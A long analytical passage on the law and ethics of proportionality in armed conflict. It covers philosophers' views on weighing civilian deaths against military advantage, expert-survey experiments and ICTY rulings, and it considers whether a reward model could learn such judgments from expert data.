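Somebody has to decide which grade of harm matches which grade of advantage. A writer whom van den Boogaard cites suggests that armed forces might generally treat two to four expected civilian casualties as moderate and five or more as substantial. But nothing about the number five makes it a better match for a substantial advantage than fifty. Van den Boogaard also does not assume that equal grades always balance. Marginal damage for a marginal advantage is probably excessive, because such a small advantage is unlikely to be "concrete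 and direct". The grid helps to record comparisons and keep them consistent, but an officer has to make some of them before drawing it.

A formula proposed in Spanish by Javier Guisández Gómez has the same problem. It divides military advantage by collateral damage, and Noll dismisses it because it doesn't explain how to put a number on either. According to Van den Boogaard, Guisández Gómez awards points for features of the target, such as its importance to each side and its distance. Such points could rank targets, but dividing them by a number of deaths requires much more than a ranking, because the result depends on the scale chosen for the points.

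Noll proposes as the third element a people, or demos, whose potential the commander must preserve when deciding about the civilians an attack endangers. He worries that commanders will otherwise measure both civilian harm and military advantage against the sovereignty of their own state. That worry is reasonable, but his proposal does little to help a commander judge how many civilian deaths a particular target would justify.

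Premise 3 also affects comparisons within civilian harm, which includes deaths, injuries and damaged objects. The experts in Quebec agreed that life counts for more than property. One suggested that every commander would choose a weapon that destroyed 30 stores over one that killed 10 civilians. They disagreed about whether property damage could ever outweigh a single life. If a difference in kind ruled out comparison, officers could not determine which of two attacks would do more civilian harm. Jordan's complaint about the pork case seems to apply here too.

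### Counting lives on both sides

Premise 3 would be false in at least some cases if military advantage could be converted into lives saved. One expert in Quebec argued that the problem of comparing unlike things disappears when an attack is meant to foil an unlawful enemy attack on civilians, because civilian lives are then on both sides of the comparison. The question of how to balance those lives remains.

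The experts disagreed about whether saving civilians is a "military" advantage. Several thought it must be, because a low-level fighter may have almost no military value. If only that value counted, it could be unlawful to stop him from committing an attack like that of 11 September 2001 whenever a few civilians were near him. Others thought that preventing a crime was closer to law enforcement. One doubt Gisel records is that nobody could contemplate incidentally killing 3,000 to 4,000 civilians to stop fighters who were planning such an attack. This suggests that a strike would not be acceptable merely because it saved about as many civilians as it killed.

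Philosophers who use the same unit also disagree about the rate. Hurka thinks a government may give some preference to its own civilians, and so may kill somewhat more enemy civilians as a side effect than it saves of its own. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, holds that an attack must prevent substantially more harm to innocent people than it causes. He nevertheless thinks that judgments can be surprisingly precise when the harms being compared are of the same type, and he seems right that a common unit helps. Someone who accepts his standard can at least rule out an attack that kills ten civilians to save nine.

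Soldiers' lives are another possible unit of comparison. Hurka argues that a nation may favour its soldiers because they are its own, but that soldiers have accepted a risk of death that enemy civilians have not. He can find no deeper value that settles how much each reason counts, so he relies on intuition and treats the lives as roughly equal. On his view, an attack is wrong if it kills significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers it saves. The comparison is inexact, so an attack that kills 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is not necessarily disproportionate.

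McMahan considers a law that would compare civilian harm only with the harm that the attackers themselves avoid. Such a law might allow one civilian death if it were unavoidable in saving two combatants. He grants that these effects are "obviously commensurable" but calls the proposal hopeless. It would differ from the present rule, since destroying an ammunition dump can bring a large military advantage even if it saves none of the soldiers who attack it.

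Some people instead count the enemy fighters killed. In December 2023, an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, described a ratio of two Palestinian civilians killed for every Hamas fighter as "tremendously positive". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* calls this a severe misapplication of the law, which applies to individual attacks and never to a conflict as a whole. Even for a single attack, a body count would be a misleading measure of military advantage. Killing one commander may bring a greater advantage than killing twenty sentries, and destroying an empty bridge may bring more than either.

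Noll recounts a 2002 meeting at which staff of the Israel Defense Forces' international law department wrote down how many Palestinian bachelors aged 18 to 45 could die to avert an attack that was certain to kill one Israeli man in the same age range. The answers ranged from zero to "as many as needed". The department's head, Reisner, answered two, and later remarked that eight did not seem right. He also noticed that the answers varied with people's age, family situation and political outlook. Both sides of the comparison were counted in lives, so the lack of a common unit cannot explain the disagreement.

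The advantage of destroying most targets is harder to convert into lives saved. Destroying a fuel depot may save people eventually, but the number depends on how the war goes, and the law disregards gains that are too remote. Armed forces may not know what their attacks are achieving. Noll cites two analysts with first-hand experience of American operations in Afghanistan who found the methods for assessing progress badly flawed, and one of them listed "junk arithmetic" among the causes. This practical problem is serious, but it comes from ignorance, and better information might reduce it.

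### What the advantage is for

Hurka connects the two sides in a more general way, arguing that military advantage can justify civilian deaths only because of the further goods it leads to, such as defending people against aggression or preventing a massacre. Asking how many deaths a bridge is worth is baffling because the bridge has no importance of its own here. It makes more sense to ask how many deaths a given contribution to stopping a genocide would justify.

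This replaces advantage with something that plainly matters, but it does not provide a unit for comparing it with civilian harm. Hurka finds the defence of a nation's sovereignty and the suffering that war causes "irreducibly diverse", so he has to compare them by direct intuition. He reaches definite answers in extreme cases. He thinks defending a large democracy against total absorption can justify a war, but defending Czechoslovakia in 1968 could not, because it risked a global nuclear war. For smaller countries and more limited invasions, he finds no definite answer.

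Hurka's account is also easier to use in ethics than in law. When officers judge the importance of a target, the law requires them to leave out political gains and the justice of the war, so they may not consider the goods that, on Hurka's view, explain why the military advantage matters.

McMahan objects that even if military advantage and civilian deaths can be compared, the advantage may have no moral weight to set against the deaths. Military advantage is a means, and it is good only if the end is good. A military advantage was good for the Nazis, but that kind of benefit cannot offset harm to innocent people. Similarly, when a man murders a rich uncle, nobody thinks the inheritance counts towards making the killing proportionate.

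On this view, attacks by soldiers fighting an unjust war usually achieve nothing of value to weigh against civilian deaths, so almost every attack of theirs that harms civilians is morally disproportionate. Soldiers on the just side still face the difficult comparison. Hurka accepts this implication about the morality of war. Both philosophers nevertheless think the law should probably continue to treat the two sides alike, partly because each side usually believes its own cause is just.

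McMahan adds that, for the unjust side, any legal answer to how much advantage justifies a given number of deaths must be arbitrary in at least one important sense. An arbitrary standard can still be consistent, so officers could learn their armed forces' standard through training, and a reward model could perhaps learn it from them. But if McMahan is right, a model could predict these legal judgments perfectly without having learned when killing civilians is morally justified.

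### Clear cases at both ends

The conclusion that no attack is excessive is hard to reconcile with the easy cases in military manuals. Manuals call it excessive to bombard a village because of one sniper, to bomb an isolated fuel tanker in a densely populated city, or to destroy a whole town to eliminate a small pocket of enemy forces. The easy cases also include a permissible attack, on an ammunition dump with a farmer nearby.

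Gisel notes that a few of these examples would already violate the separate ban on attacking civilians. Someone who shells a village might be treating the whole village as the target, and we could condemn that without weighing harm against advantage. We can avoid this problem by supposing that the attackers aim only at the sniper, have no less destructive way of reaching him, and expect to kill two hundred villagers. The attack still seems plainly excessive, and the only remaining reason is that two hundred deaths are too many for one sniper.

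If civilian harm and military advantage were always incomparable, this judgment would be mistaken, and so would the judgment that the farmer's death does not make the attack on the dump excessive. It is much more likely that the two can sometimes be compared. These cases resemble that of Mozart and Talentlessi, where a very large difference settles a comparison between things of different kinds.

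The easy cases do not show that every case has an answer. Suppose that more and more civilians live beside the ammunition dump. With one farmer there, the attack is clearly not excessive, and with an entire city around the dump, it clearly is. In between, competent officers become unsure or start to disagree. There might be an exact number at which the harm becomes excessive, or a range of numbers for which neither answer is clearly right. The second possibility is the form of the incommensurability claim that remains plausible, as a claim about particular attacks.

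### Two plans and one fewer death

A hypothetical case with exact numbers helps show what the claim implies. A planning staff has enough aircraft for one strike and is considering three plans.

| Plan | Military effect | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | Disables a command post | 6 |
| A+ | Disables the same command post | 5 |
| B | Destroys a fuel depot | 1 |

Plan A+ might be the same strike as plan A, launched after one resident of a neighbouring house has left for work. It brings the same advantage with one fewer death, so everyone agrees that A+ is better than A.

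The command post must be the more valuable target. If the two targets were worth the same, B would clearly be better because it would kill fewer people. Suppose that disabling the command post would disrupt the enemy more than losing the fuel, and that experts who have studied the plans cannot rank A against B. They think neither is better overall, considering both military gain and civilian deaths. They say the same about A+ and B.

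Under the small-improvement test, if A and B were equally good, then A+, which is better than A, would also be better than B. The experts deny that A+ is better than B, so they cannot consistently regard A and B as equally good. They also deny that either A or B is better than the other. If their judgments are correct, A and B are incommensurable.

The test requires a small improvement only because a large one might settle the comparison. Saving a life may seem too large an improvement, but if it does not settle the comparison, the case for incommensurability is stronger than it would be if the plans differed by one broken window.

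A more practical worry is that the experts may not have responded to the difference between A and A+. Estimates of civilian deaths are uncertain, and an officer might treat five and six as the same forecast. The suggested scale also puts A and A+ in the same grade, because its highest grade begins at five casualties. An experimenter would therefore need to check that the experts prefer A+ when they see it beside A. Even then, the test would not show whether the missing ranking reflects ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability.

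### Ranking attacks and judging one excessive

The law requires the staff to judge whether each plan's expected harm would be excessive in relation to that plan's advantage, not to decide which of these plans is best. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, distinguishes this question from necessity. Proportionality compares the good and bad effects of a single act, while necessity compares the act with other ways of achieving the same aim.

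He illustrates the difference with a soldier on the unjust side who is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 people. The defenders can stop him with a weapon that injures him briefly or with one that leaves him in pain for life. Using the more harmful weapon would be unnecessary, because the other works just as well, but it would not be disproportionate, because lasting pain for one attacker is not excessive when it saves 1,000 people.

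Plans A and A+ are related in the same way. If A+ is feasible, the staff should not launch A, because A causes an unnecessary death. They can conclude this without deciding whether six deaths would be excessive. Hurka, unlike McMahan, would allow an attack to count as disproportionate compared with a less harmful alternative. Their disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both would reject A when A+ is available.

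The choice between A and B differs because the plans have different aims. McMahan calls the value of pursuing some other aim an opportunity cost, and argues that it is relevant to neither proportionality nor necessity, though it may affect what someone ought to do. The treaty's duty to choose the least harmful of several similarly valuable targets does not apply either, because the command post is worth considerably more than the depot. The law may therefore permit both A+ and B and leave the choice to the commander.

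An expert could therefore be certain that A+ and B are both lawful and still be unable to rank them. Conversely, if the depot turned out to be almost empty and the command post almost abandoned, both attacks might be excessive, even if one was obviously worse. Comparing attacks can sometimes help determine whether one is excessive. If five deaths are excessive for the command post, six are too, because the advantage is the same, but it doesn't follow that B is excessive.

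Incommensurability affects the legal question more directly when the choice is between attacking and holding fire. The expert in Quebec who found no straight answer about the attack on al-Baghdadi may have had this in mind. But "neither is better" does not quite answer the legal question, because the rule forbids an attack only if the harm is excessive. Van den Boogaard would say that a commander who attacks within the disputed zone has not broken the rule.

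Experts' choices between attacks A and B can teach a reward model which attacks they prefer, but not where harm becomes excessive. The experts would make the same choices whether they considered both attacks lawful or neither. A developer would therefore have to ask them about each attack separately, and whether its expected harm to civilians is excessive.

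## How far experts agree when asked to judge attacks

A reward model can learn where harm becomes excessive only from people who can identify that point. Several research teams have asked lawyers, philosophers and military officers to judge descriptions of attacks. The experts mostly agreed about which facts make an attack easier to justify but disagreed widely about how many deaths were too many.

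### A headquarters and an air base

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment. Three members of the team, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, had already described its scenarios and results in a 2019 Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US residents who broadly matched the country's population. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and 62% had combat experience. About 70% of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry.

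Everyone read about the same war, in which Country B has invaded Country A without justification to annex a large territory. After two weeks both sides have suffered heavy losses, and A has slowed the invasion but not reversed it. In one scenario, A can strike B's general headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value because it would damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can strike a relatively small air base. B has two more bases, so the strike would bring only a tactical gain by reducing air attacks in the area. Both targets are close to a densely populated area, and the chance to strike will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers specified that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that nobody would confuse proportionality with necessity.

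Participants first decided whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. Those who accepted it then chose one of four answers:

- A may attack only if the strike endangers no civilians.
- A may attack at almost any cost in civilian lives.
- A may attack only if the strike kills no more than a certain number of civilians, which the participant fills in.
- I cannot give a reasoned answer.

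The researchers also varied details that should not affect the maximum number. Some participants read that the strike would kill about 30 civilians, some read about a strike that had already happened, and the order of the two targets changed from group to group.

### How far apart the answers were

The academics and officers understood the rule better than the lay people did. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while the lay people's answers were spread fairly evenly across the extremes and the middle. The academics and officers also tended to permit more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires, while the lay people showed no statistically significant difference between the two targets.

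But the numbers that people filled in varied enormously, as these figures for the maximum acceptable civilian deaths show:

| | Academics | Officers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Headquarters: people who named a number | 66 | 99 | 196 |
| Air base: median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |
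| Air base: people who named a number | 69 | 99 | 160 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would allow no more than 50 deaths and another quarter would allow at least 500. The officers disagreed almost as much. The averages are not useful because a few people gave very large answers. The officers' mean for the headquarters was 11,448, and one officer's answer of one million would account for most of that.

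Neither academic field nor combat experience explained the spread, but nationality explained some of it. Israeli officers and non-American academics named lower numbers than their American colleagues and agreed more with one another. Statman and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the range of the middle half of the answers by the median, and treated a result of 1 or less as acceptable. Non-American academics came closest, at 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 for the same target. The researchers suggest that people notice differences less as numbers grow, so answers vary more in groups that name higher numbers. That would explain a wider range, but it seems unlikely to explain the gap between 1.15 and 5.43, because the measure already divides by the median.

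The evidence of bias is weaker. The figure of 30 seemed to influence the academics and lay people, and the academics' answers seemed to depend on which target they read about first. These estimates are imprecise. The officers showed no clear sign of either effect.

De Wijze and colleagues conclude that civilians cannot count on the proportionality rule to protect them, even when armies try to follow it. Three of the researchers go further in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), where they seriously doubt that experts can give practical guidance on proportionality. They suggest approaching it through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides.

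This may be too pessimistic, because two experts with very different maximums would still agree about any strike with an expected death toll below both maximums or above both. Of the officers who named a number, about three-quarters would permit a strike on the headquarters if they expected it to kill 30 civilians, and about a quarter would permit it if they expected it to kill 200. Disagreement should be much rarer at three deaths or at twenty thousand. Statman and colleagues accept that experts can reliably recognise extreme cases, but point out that most real attacks fall in between.

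Some of the disagreement may have been about how large the military advantage was, as the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests in a response printed with the Hebrew report. The researchers had described the advantage only as considerable and added that nobody could predict its exact effect on the war. One officer may have imagined the invasion collapsing within days, while another imagined a deputy taking over by evening. Those two could agree exactly about proportionality, that is, about how many deaths a given advantage justifies, and still write very different numbers.

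Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into a number of permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be", he concluded, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. But the experiment did not specify the military value, so the answers don't show how much the participants' coefficients differed.

### Facts, politics and outcomes

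An earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), varied the facts more systematically. 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them master's students in law, each judged one of 16 versions of a plan to kill terrorist operatives in Gaza. The versions combined four goals with four levels of potential harm to people's rights. The least worthy goal was punishment, and the worthiest was to prevent a severe attack by killing senior operatives. In the most harmful version, the target was a car in an urban area, and the experts were not told whether the army could arrest the operatives instead. In the least harmful version, the target was a motorcycle outside the urban area, and the experts were told that arrest was not possible.

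The experts' verdicts shifted in the direction the law implies. Changing the strike's purpose from punishment to prevention raised the chance of a favourable verdict by 20 percentage points, and moving the car out of the urban area raised it by about 24. Making the prevented attack more severe had no detectable effect, even though severity bears directly on how much the strike would achieve.

Verdicts varied more with politics than with any single change to the plan. The chance of a favourable verdict was 91% among hawks on the Arab–Israeli conflict, 78% in the political centre and 52% among doves. This is a correlation, since researchers cannot assign people their politics. Hawks and doves did not detectably differ in how they responded to the facts, so they seem to have agreed on which way each fact counts but differed in how readily they gave a favourable verdict overall. A reward model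 could learn their shared response to the facts, but if a developer pooled all their verdicts, the model's baseline would match neither group's.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues infer that in practice incommensurability is "not as serious as could have been expected", but their evidence for this is thin. Their main comparisons improve one side of the case and hold the other fixed. Even someone who thinks that lives and security cannot be weighed against each other can see that this makes the attack easier to justify. Each expert also judged only one plan, so we cannot tell from the data whether any individual had a complete ranking.

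Experts are also influenced by how an attack turned out, which the law tells them to ignore when judging the decision to launch it. Broude and Levy (2019) tested people for this bias in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*. One of their three scenarios was based on a 2009 air strike on two stolen fuel trucks in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. Participants read identical facts, but some learned that civilians had died and others that none had (Furze, 2019, *How do you judge tough military decisions?*).

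All four groups tended to call the attack unlawful if it had ended badly and lawful if it had ended well. Australian officers were better than most at ignoring the outcome, and Israeli students with combat experience were best. Anyone collecting verdicts on real attacks to train a reward model should therefore withhold the outcome from the people judging them. Otherwise, the model may learn to score attacks by how they happened to turn out.

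Judgments also depend on who people assume the victims are. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,204 lay people. In the first, a pilot could bomb a farmhouse and kill an Islamic State fighter who made chemical weapons, along with one other person. When that person was an innocent farmer, 24.2% of participants favoured bombing, compared with 58.5% when they knew nothing about the person. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do roughly the opposite and treat people as civilians in case of doubt. Officers who know the rule might well answer differently, but an experimenter should still state that the bystanders are civilians.

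### The strike on al-Baghdadi

The experts in Quebec discussed cases aloud instead of filling in numbers, and were more optimistic. One saw no straight answer to whether it was proportionate to strike al-Baghdadi when about 15 civilian deaths were expected, but most of the experts were untroubled by this. Gisel reports the view that commanders may weigh such a case differently but share an understanding of the outer limit of what is reasonable. One expert compared this leeway to the "margin of appreciation" in European human rights law, which gives national authorities some discretion.

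The survey supports this belief only in part. Most officers' limits for the headquarters were in the tens or hundreds, but at least one officer named a number probably far above any limit the Quebec experts had in mind. Some experts at the meeting had received radically different answers from different militaries to the same hypothetical case. One expert attributed the differences partly to training, which may be poor where a regular army has absorbed rebel forces after a civil war. Poor training is a less convincing explanation for the gap between American and Israeli officers, who learn the same rule.

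Killing one leader is different from disabling an invading army's headquarters, so fifteen deaths may not be modest even though it is below the survey's medians. In recent conflicts, several militaries have also lowered the number of expected civilian deaths a commander can accept without higher approval, from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero. An officer used to such limits could consider fifteen a lot.

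"No straight answer" sounds closer to incommensurability than anything in the surveys, but it is ambiguous. The expert may have been unable to work out the answer, may have expected reasonable commanders to disagree, or may have thought there was no answer. A follow-up question would probably have shown which of these the expert meant.

### Disagreement between experts and gaps within one

None of these experiments shows that experts regard any attacks as incommensurable. Suppose one officer is sure that the headquarters justifies up to 40 deaths, and another is sure that it justifies up to 400. Their limits differ by a factor of ten, but each officer has an answer for every case.

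Now suppose that two other officers agree completely. Both think that 40 deaths would be acceptable, that anything over 400 would be excessive, and that there is no definite answer in between. The form asks for a single maximum. One officer writes 40 to be safe, and the other writes 400 because nothing below that is clearly forbidden. Their forms would be identical to those of the first two officers.

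Respondents who must give a number cannot say that they think none exists. The option "I cannot give a reasoned answer" let them decline, but people could choose it for very different reasons. Some may have needed to know more about the headquarters or found the question distasteful, while others may have thought hard and concluded that no such number exists. Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers named a number for the headquarters. Some of the rest had rejected the target or chosen an extreme answer. Statman and colleagues do not report how many said that they could not answer, although that group may include the respondents most relevant here, those who think there is no number to give.

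Even the signs of bias are ambiguous. An academic whose number changes with the order of the targets may have a definite limit and be misjudging it. But the order would also easily sway someone who thinks any limit between 50 and 500 is defensible and picks one more or less arbitrarily.

Researchers could improve the survey by asking each expert for two numbers, the most deaths at which the attack is clearly not excessive and the fewest at which it clearly is. An expert with a sharp limit could answer 40 and 41, and another could answer 40 and 400. The researchers could then compare the gap between each expert's two numbers with the differences between experts.

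### The small-improvement test with a single expert

A gap between two numbers might only reflect caution. The small-improvement test is more informative because it checks whether an expert who can't rank two plans is treating them as equal. It requires several judgments from the same person, who could compare the planning staff's three plans: attacking the command post and killing six civilians (A) or five (A+), or attacking the fuel depot and killing one (B).

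The experimenter would first settle details that the earlier studies left open. The briefing would describe each strike's effect on the enemy and how long it would last, identify the bystanders as civilians, and leave out the outcome. It would also specify how to compare the plans, such as "better overall, considering only expected civilian harm and military advantage". The expert would see the pairs in random order, mixed with unrelated cases, and choose one of five answers: the first plan is better; the second is better; they are equally good; neither is better, and they are not equal; or I don't know.

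The instructions have to explain the difference between "equally good" and "neither, and not equal" without teaching experts the pattern that the test is meant to detect. Telling them that a small improvement always breaks an exact tie, for example, would do this. Examples from outside war would be safer, such as two identical banknotes for "equally good" and two very different careers for "neither, and not equal."

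| A+ compared with A | A compared with B | A+ compared with B | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is better | Equally good | A+ is better | The expert treats A and B as equal |
| A+ is better | Neither, and not equal | Neither, and not equal | The expert treats A and B as incommensurable |
| A+ is better | Equally good | Equally good | By "equal", the expert means roughly equal |
| A+ is better | I don't know | I don't know | The expert is in doubt |
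| Equally good | Any answer | Any answer | The expert disregarded one death, so the test fails |

An expert could produce the second pattern by guessing, so the experimenter should repeat the pairs a few weeks later and check whether the answers stay the same. Some experts might also choose "neither, and not equal" only because the form offers it. A few easy pairs, built from the clear cases in military manuals, would reveal this.

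The experimenter could then vary the number of deaths in plan A one at a time. An expert might prefer A if it kills three civilians or fewer, prefer B if A kills twelve or more, and choose "neither, and not equal" for the numbers in between. Mapping this middle range for every expert would separate the two explanations. If the ranges are narrow and fall in different places, the experts disagree. If the ranges are wide and overlap, the experts largely agree that some pairs have no ranking, and much of the scatter in the earlier survey could have come from how people pick a number when they have to.

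A second group of experts could judge the same pairs on a form that offers only "the first is better" and "the second is better", like the forms developers often use to collect preference data. If this group split evenly while most of the first group answered "neither, and not equal", the even split would result from the form rather than from a disagreement between two camps.

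## How courts and tribunals have reviewed proportionality

Very few court rulings on real attacks compare civilian harm with military advantage. Judges have usually decided these cases on other grounds, and when they did weigh harm against advantage, they tended to announce the result in a sentence or two. The rulings are therefore of limited use to anyone who wants to know how people make this comparison, including a developer looking for training data, even though judges, unlike experts answering surveys, have to explain their answers.

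### Standards of review

Most of the case law comes from the UN's International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In 1999 its prosecutor asked a committee whether to investigate NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia during the Kosovo war. The committee's report, published in 2000, lists four questions that the proportionality rule leaves open: how much weight to give military advantage and civilian harm, which effects to count, over what period and area to count them, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians.

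The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would choose the same weights, so it settled on those of the "reasonable military commander". A court then knows whose weights to use but not what they are. A commander will also probably give military advantage more weight than the lawyer would, so the choice is not neutral. And if American and Israeli officers set very different limits in a survey, reasonable commanders may not all share a single set of weights.

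The tribunal's judges put the test differently in 2003, when they convicted Stanislav Galić, the commander of the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. This test is mostly about facts. It prevents attackers from pleading ignorance of something they should have checked, and courts from relying on information that emerged later. It doesn't determine how many casualties are excessive, so a court still needs someone's judgment about how much weight to give civilian harm and military advantage.

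The judges in the Galić case did assess proportionality for one incident, in June 1993, when two shells hit a crowd of about 200 people, many of them children, at a football match in Sarajevo. A significant number of soldiers were also there. The judges wrote that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be excessive even if the soldiers had been the target. But this was an extreme case, and Galić's conviction concerned attacks on civilians, which are unlawful without any weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

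The International Criminal Court (ICC)'s standard could favour attackers more. Normally, its prosecutors don't have to prove that defendants themselves judged their acts to be, for example, inhumane. A footnote to the court's Elements of Crimes, which help judges interpret the Rome Statute, makes an exception for excessive attacks and requires the attacker to have judged that the harm would be excessive. Taken literally, this would acquit a commander who cares so little about civilians that no amount of harm seems excessive. The footnote also requires the court to evaluate the attacker's judgment on the information available at the time, which might allow judges to reject an absurd judgment.

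Doubt also has different consequences for commanders and criminal courts. Gisel quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which says that when there is reason to hesitate about an attack, "the interests of the civilian population should prevail". A criminal court, however, has to resolve doubt in favour of the accused. If it is unclear whether an attack would be excessive, the commander should therefore hold fire, but if the attack goes ahead and the doubt remains at trial, the judge must acquit.

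### NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia

The committee first assessed the campaign as a whole. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 munitions, and about 500 civilians died. The committee concluded that these figures did not indicate a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties, "either directly or incidentally". Van den Boogaard notes that it never explained what standard it had used. One death for every 47 munitions suggests that NATO took some care, but the ratio does not account for military advantage. A low average can also hide individual attacks that were excessive. By Human Rights Watch's count, twelve of the ninety fatal incidents caused more than 60% of the deaths.

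The committee then examined five incidents in more detail. In one, a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at the Grdelica gorge as a passenger train was crossing it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee accepted that the bridge was a lawful target and that the crew had not aimed at the train. Its members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, but all advised against an investigation. They did not discuss how many passengers' deaths the bridge's military value could justify. Similarly, when NATO pilots mistook a refugee convoy near Djakovica for a military one and killed at least 70 people, the committee asked whether the aircrews and their commanders had been reckless.

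The committee came closest to a real comparison in the case of Serbia's state television station. NATO bombed the central studio in Belgrade in the early hours of 23 April 1999, killing between 10 and 17 people. NATO said the building was part of the military communications network, and some officials also called the station a propaganda machine. The committee doubted that propaganda alone could make it a lawful target. But it wrote that, if the station was a lawful target, the civilian casualties were "unfortunately high but do not appear to be clearly disproportionate".

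Broadcasting resumed within hours, so the strike on the studio seems to have achieved very little by itself. The committee replied that the strike was part of a coordinated attack on transmitters, relay stations and power supplies, and that the relevant advantage was the damage to the whole network. Measuring the advantage this way is defensible, and several states insist on it. But the committee seems to have weighed that advantage against the harm from the studio strike alone, because it names the other targets without saying how many civilians died in the strikes on them.

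The committee was also wary of adding up harm across attacks. In the earlier case against Kupreškić and others, the tribunal's judges had suggested that repeated attacks might be unlawful together even if each fell in a "grey area" between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful. The committee answered that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. This is true, but it does not fully answer the judges' suggestion, which was about attacks whose lawfulness was in doubt.

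### The shelling of Milan Martić's apartment

In August 1995, Croatia recaptured the Krajina, a region that Serb separatists had held since 1991. General Ante Gotovina commanded the Croatian forces that shelled Knin and three other towns. Between 7:30 and 8:00 on the first morning, they fired twelve shells at the apartment of the Krajina Serb leader, Milan Martić, from about 25 kilometres away. That evening they fired an unknown number of shells at another place where they believed Martić was. Both places were in mainly civilian residential areas.

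In its trial judgment, the ICTY (2011) accepted that Martić's home was a lawful target, because shelling it could disrupt his ability to move, communicate and command. The Croatian artillery chief, Marko Rajčić, testified that the aim was to harass Martić and put pressure on him, and admitted that the chance of hitting him was very slight. The judges reasoned that civilians were likely to be on the streets when the shells were fired, and that the shelling created a significant risk of many casualties. They found this risk excessive in relation to the anticipated advantage.

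This is one of the tribunal's clearest comparisons of harm and advantage, and it takes up a single paragraph of a very long judgment. The judges gave no figure for the expected casualties. Keeping Martić off balance on the first morning of the offensive may have helped the Croatian army quite a lot, but the judges didn't explain how much. They used the attack as an example and did not rule on whether the rest of the shelling of Knin, at least 900 projectiles over two days, was proportionate.

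Most of the case instead concerned where the shells had landed. If too many fell far from any military target, the gunners had probably been firing at the towns, which would be unlawful without any need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The judges therefore needed to know how far a shell might stray by accident, and three witnesses gave very different figures.

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Expected error |
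|---|---|---|
| Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range, plus 18–60 m for each outside factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, the Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 70–75 m in distance |
| Leslie, a UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns or rocket launchers | Up to 400 m "acceptable" for a first shot |

The judges settled on 200 metres as the margin of error for artillery fire. At least 50 shells had landed in parts of Knin between 300 and 700 metres from the nearest target the Croatian army had identified, and the judges concluded that the gunners had fired at those areas deliberately. They convicted Gotovina and Mladen Markač, who had commanded the special police.

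Twelve military experts protested in a motion to the tribunal. According to the SENSE Center, which documents the tribunal's work, they called the 200-metre limit "inconsistent with operational reality" and said that even under that limit, only 4% of the shells had missed military targets. That percentage is limited evidence of accuracy, because the trial judges could establish the exact point of impact for only some of the shells. A considerable portion of those had hit civilian objects or areas.

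On appeal, the ICTY (2012) found that no evidence supported the 200-metre limit and that the trial judges had not explained it. Gotovina's lawyers said that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre limit, and the prosecution did not rebut this. The appeal judges voted three to two to reject the finding that the shelling of the towns was unlawful and to quash the convictions.

The majority also gave the finding about Martić little weight as evidence that the army had attacked Knin indiscriminately. They objected that it "was not based on a concrete assessment of comparative military advantage" and that the trial judges had made no findings about the resulting damage or casualties. In a footnote, they said they did not need to decide whether the finding was wrong, so the appeal did not settle whether the attack on Martić was proportionate. The prosecution had also argued at the hearing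 that the shelling as a whole was disproportionate, but the judges refused to consider this because the written briefs had not developed the argument.

Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. Agius argued that the number of shells, the type of gun, the distance, the residential setting and the time of day were enough to support the trial judges' finding, whatever casualties followed. He was right that the finding didn't depend on actual casualties, since the rule concerns expected harm. The majority's objection about military advantage is stronger, because the trial judges had explained why the shelling offered some advantage and why it was unlikely to hit Martić, but not how much the disruption itself was worth. Still, their assessment of the chance of hitting him was a start on measuring the advantage, and the majority never explained what a sufficiently concrete assessment would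 contain.

### The Old Bridge at Mostar

The Old Bridge had crossed the Neretva at Mostar for more than four centuries. In November 1993, a tank of the Croatian Defence Council (HVO), the army of the Bosnian Croats, fired at it all day, and it collapsed. Tribess's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al* reprints the main passages of the judgments that followed.

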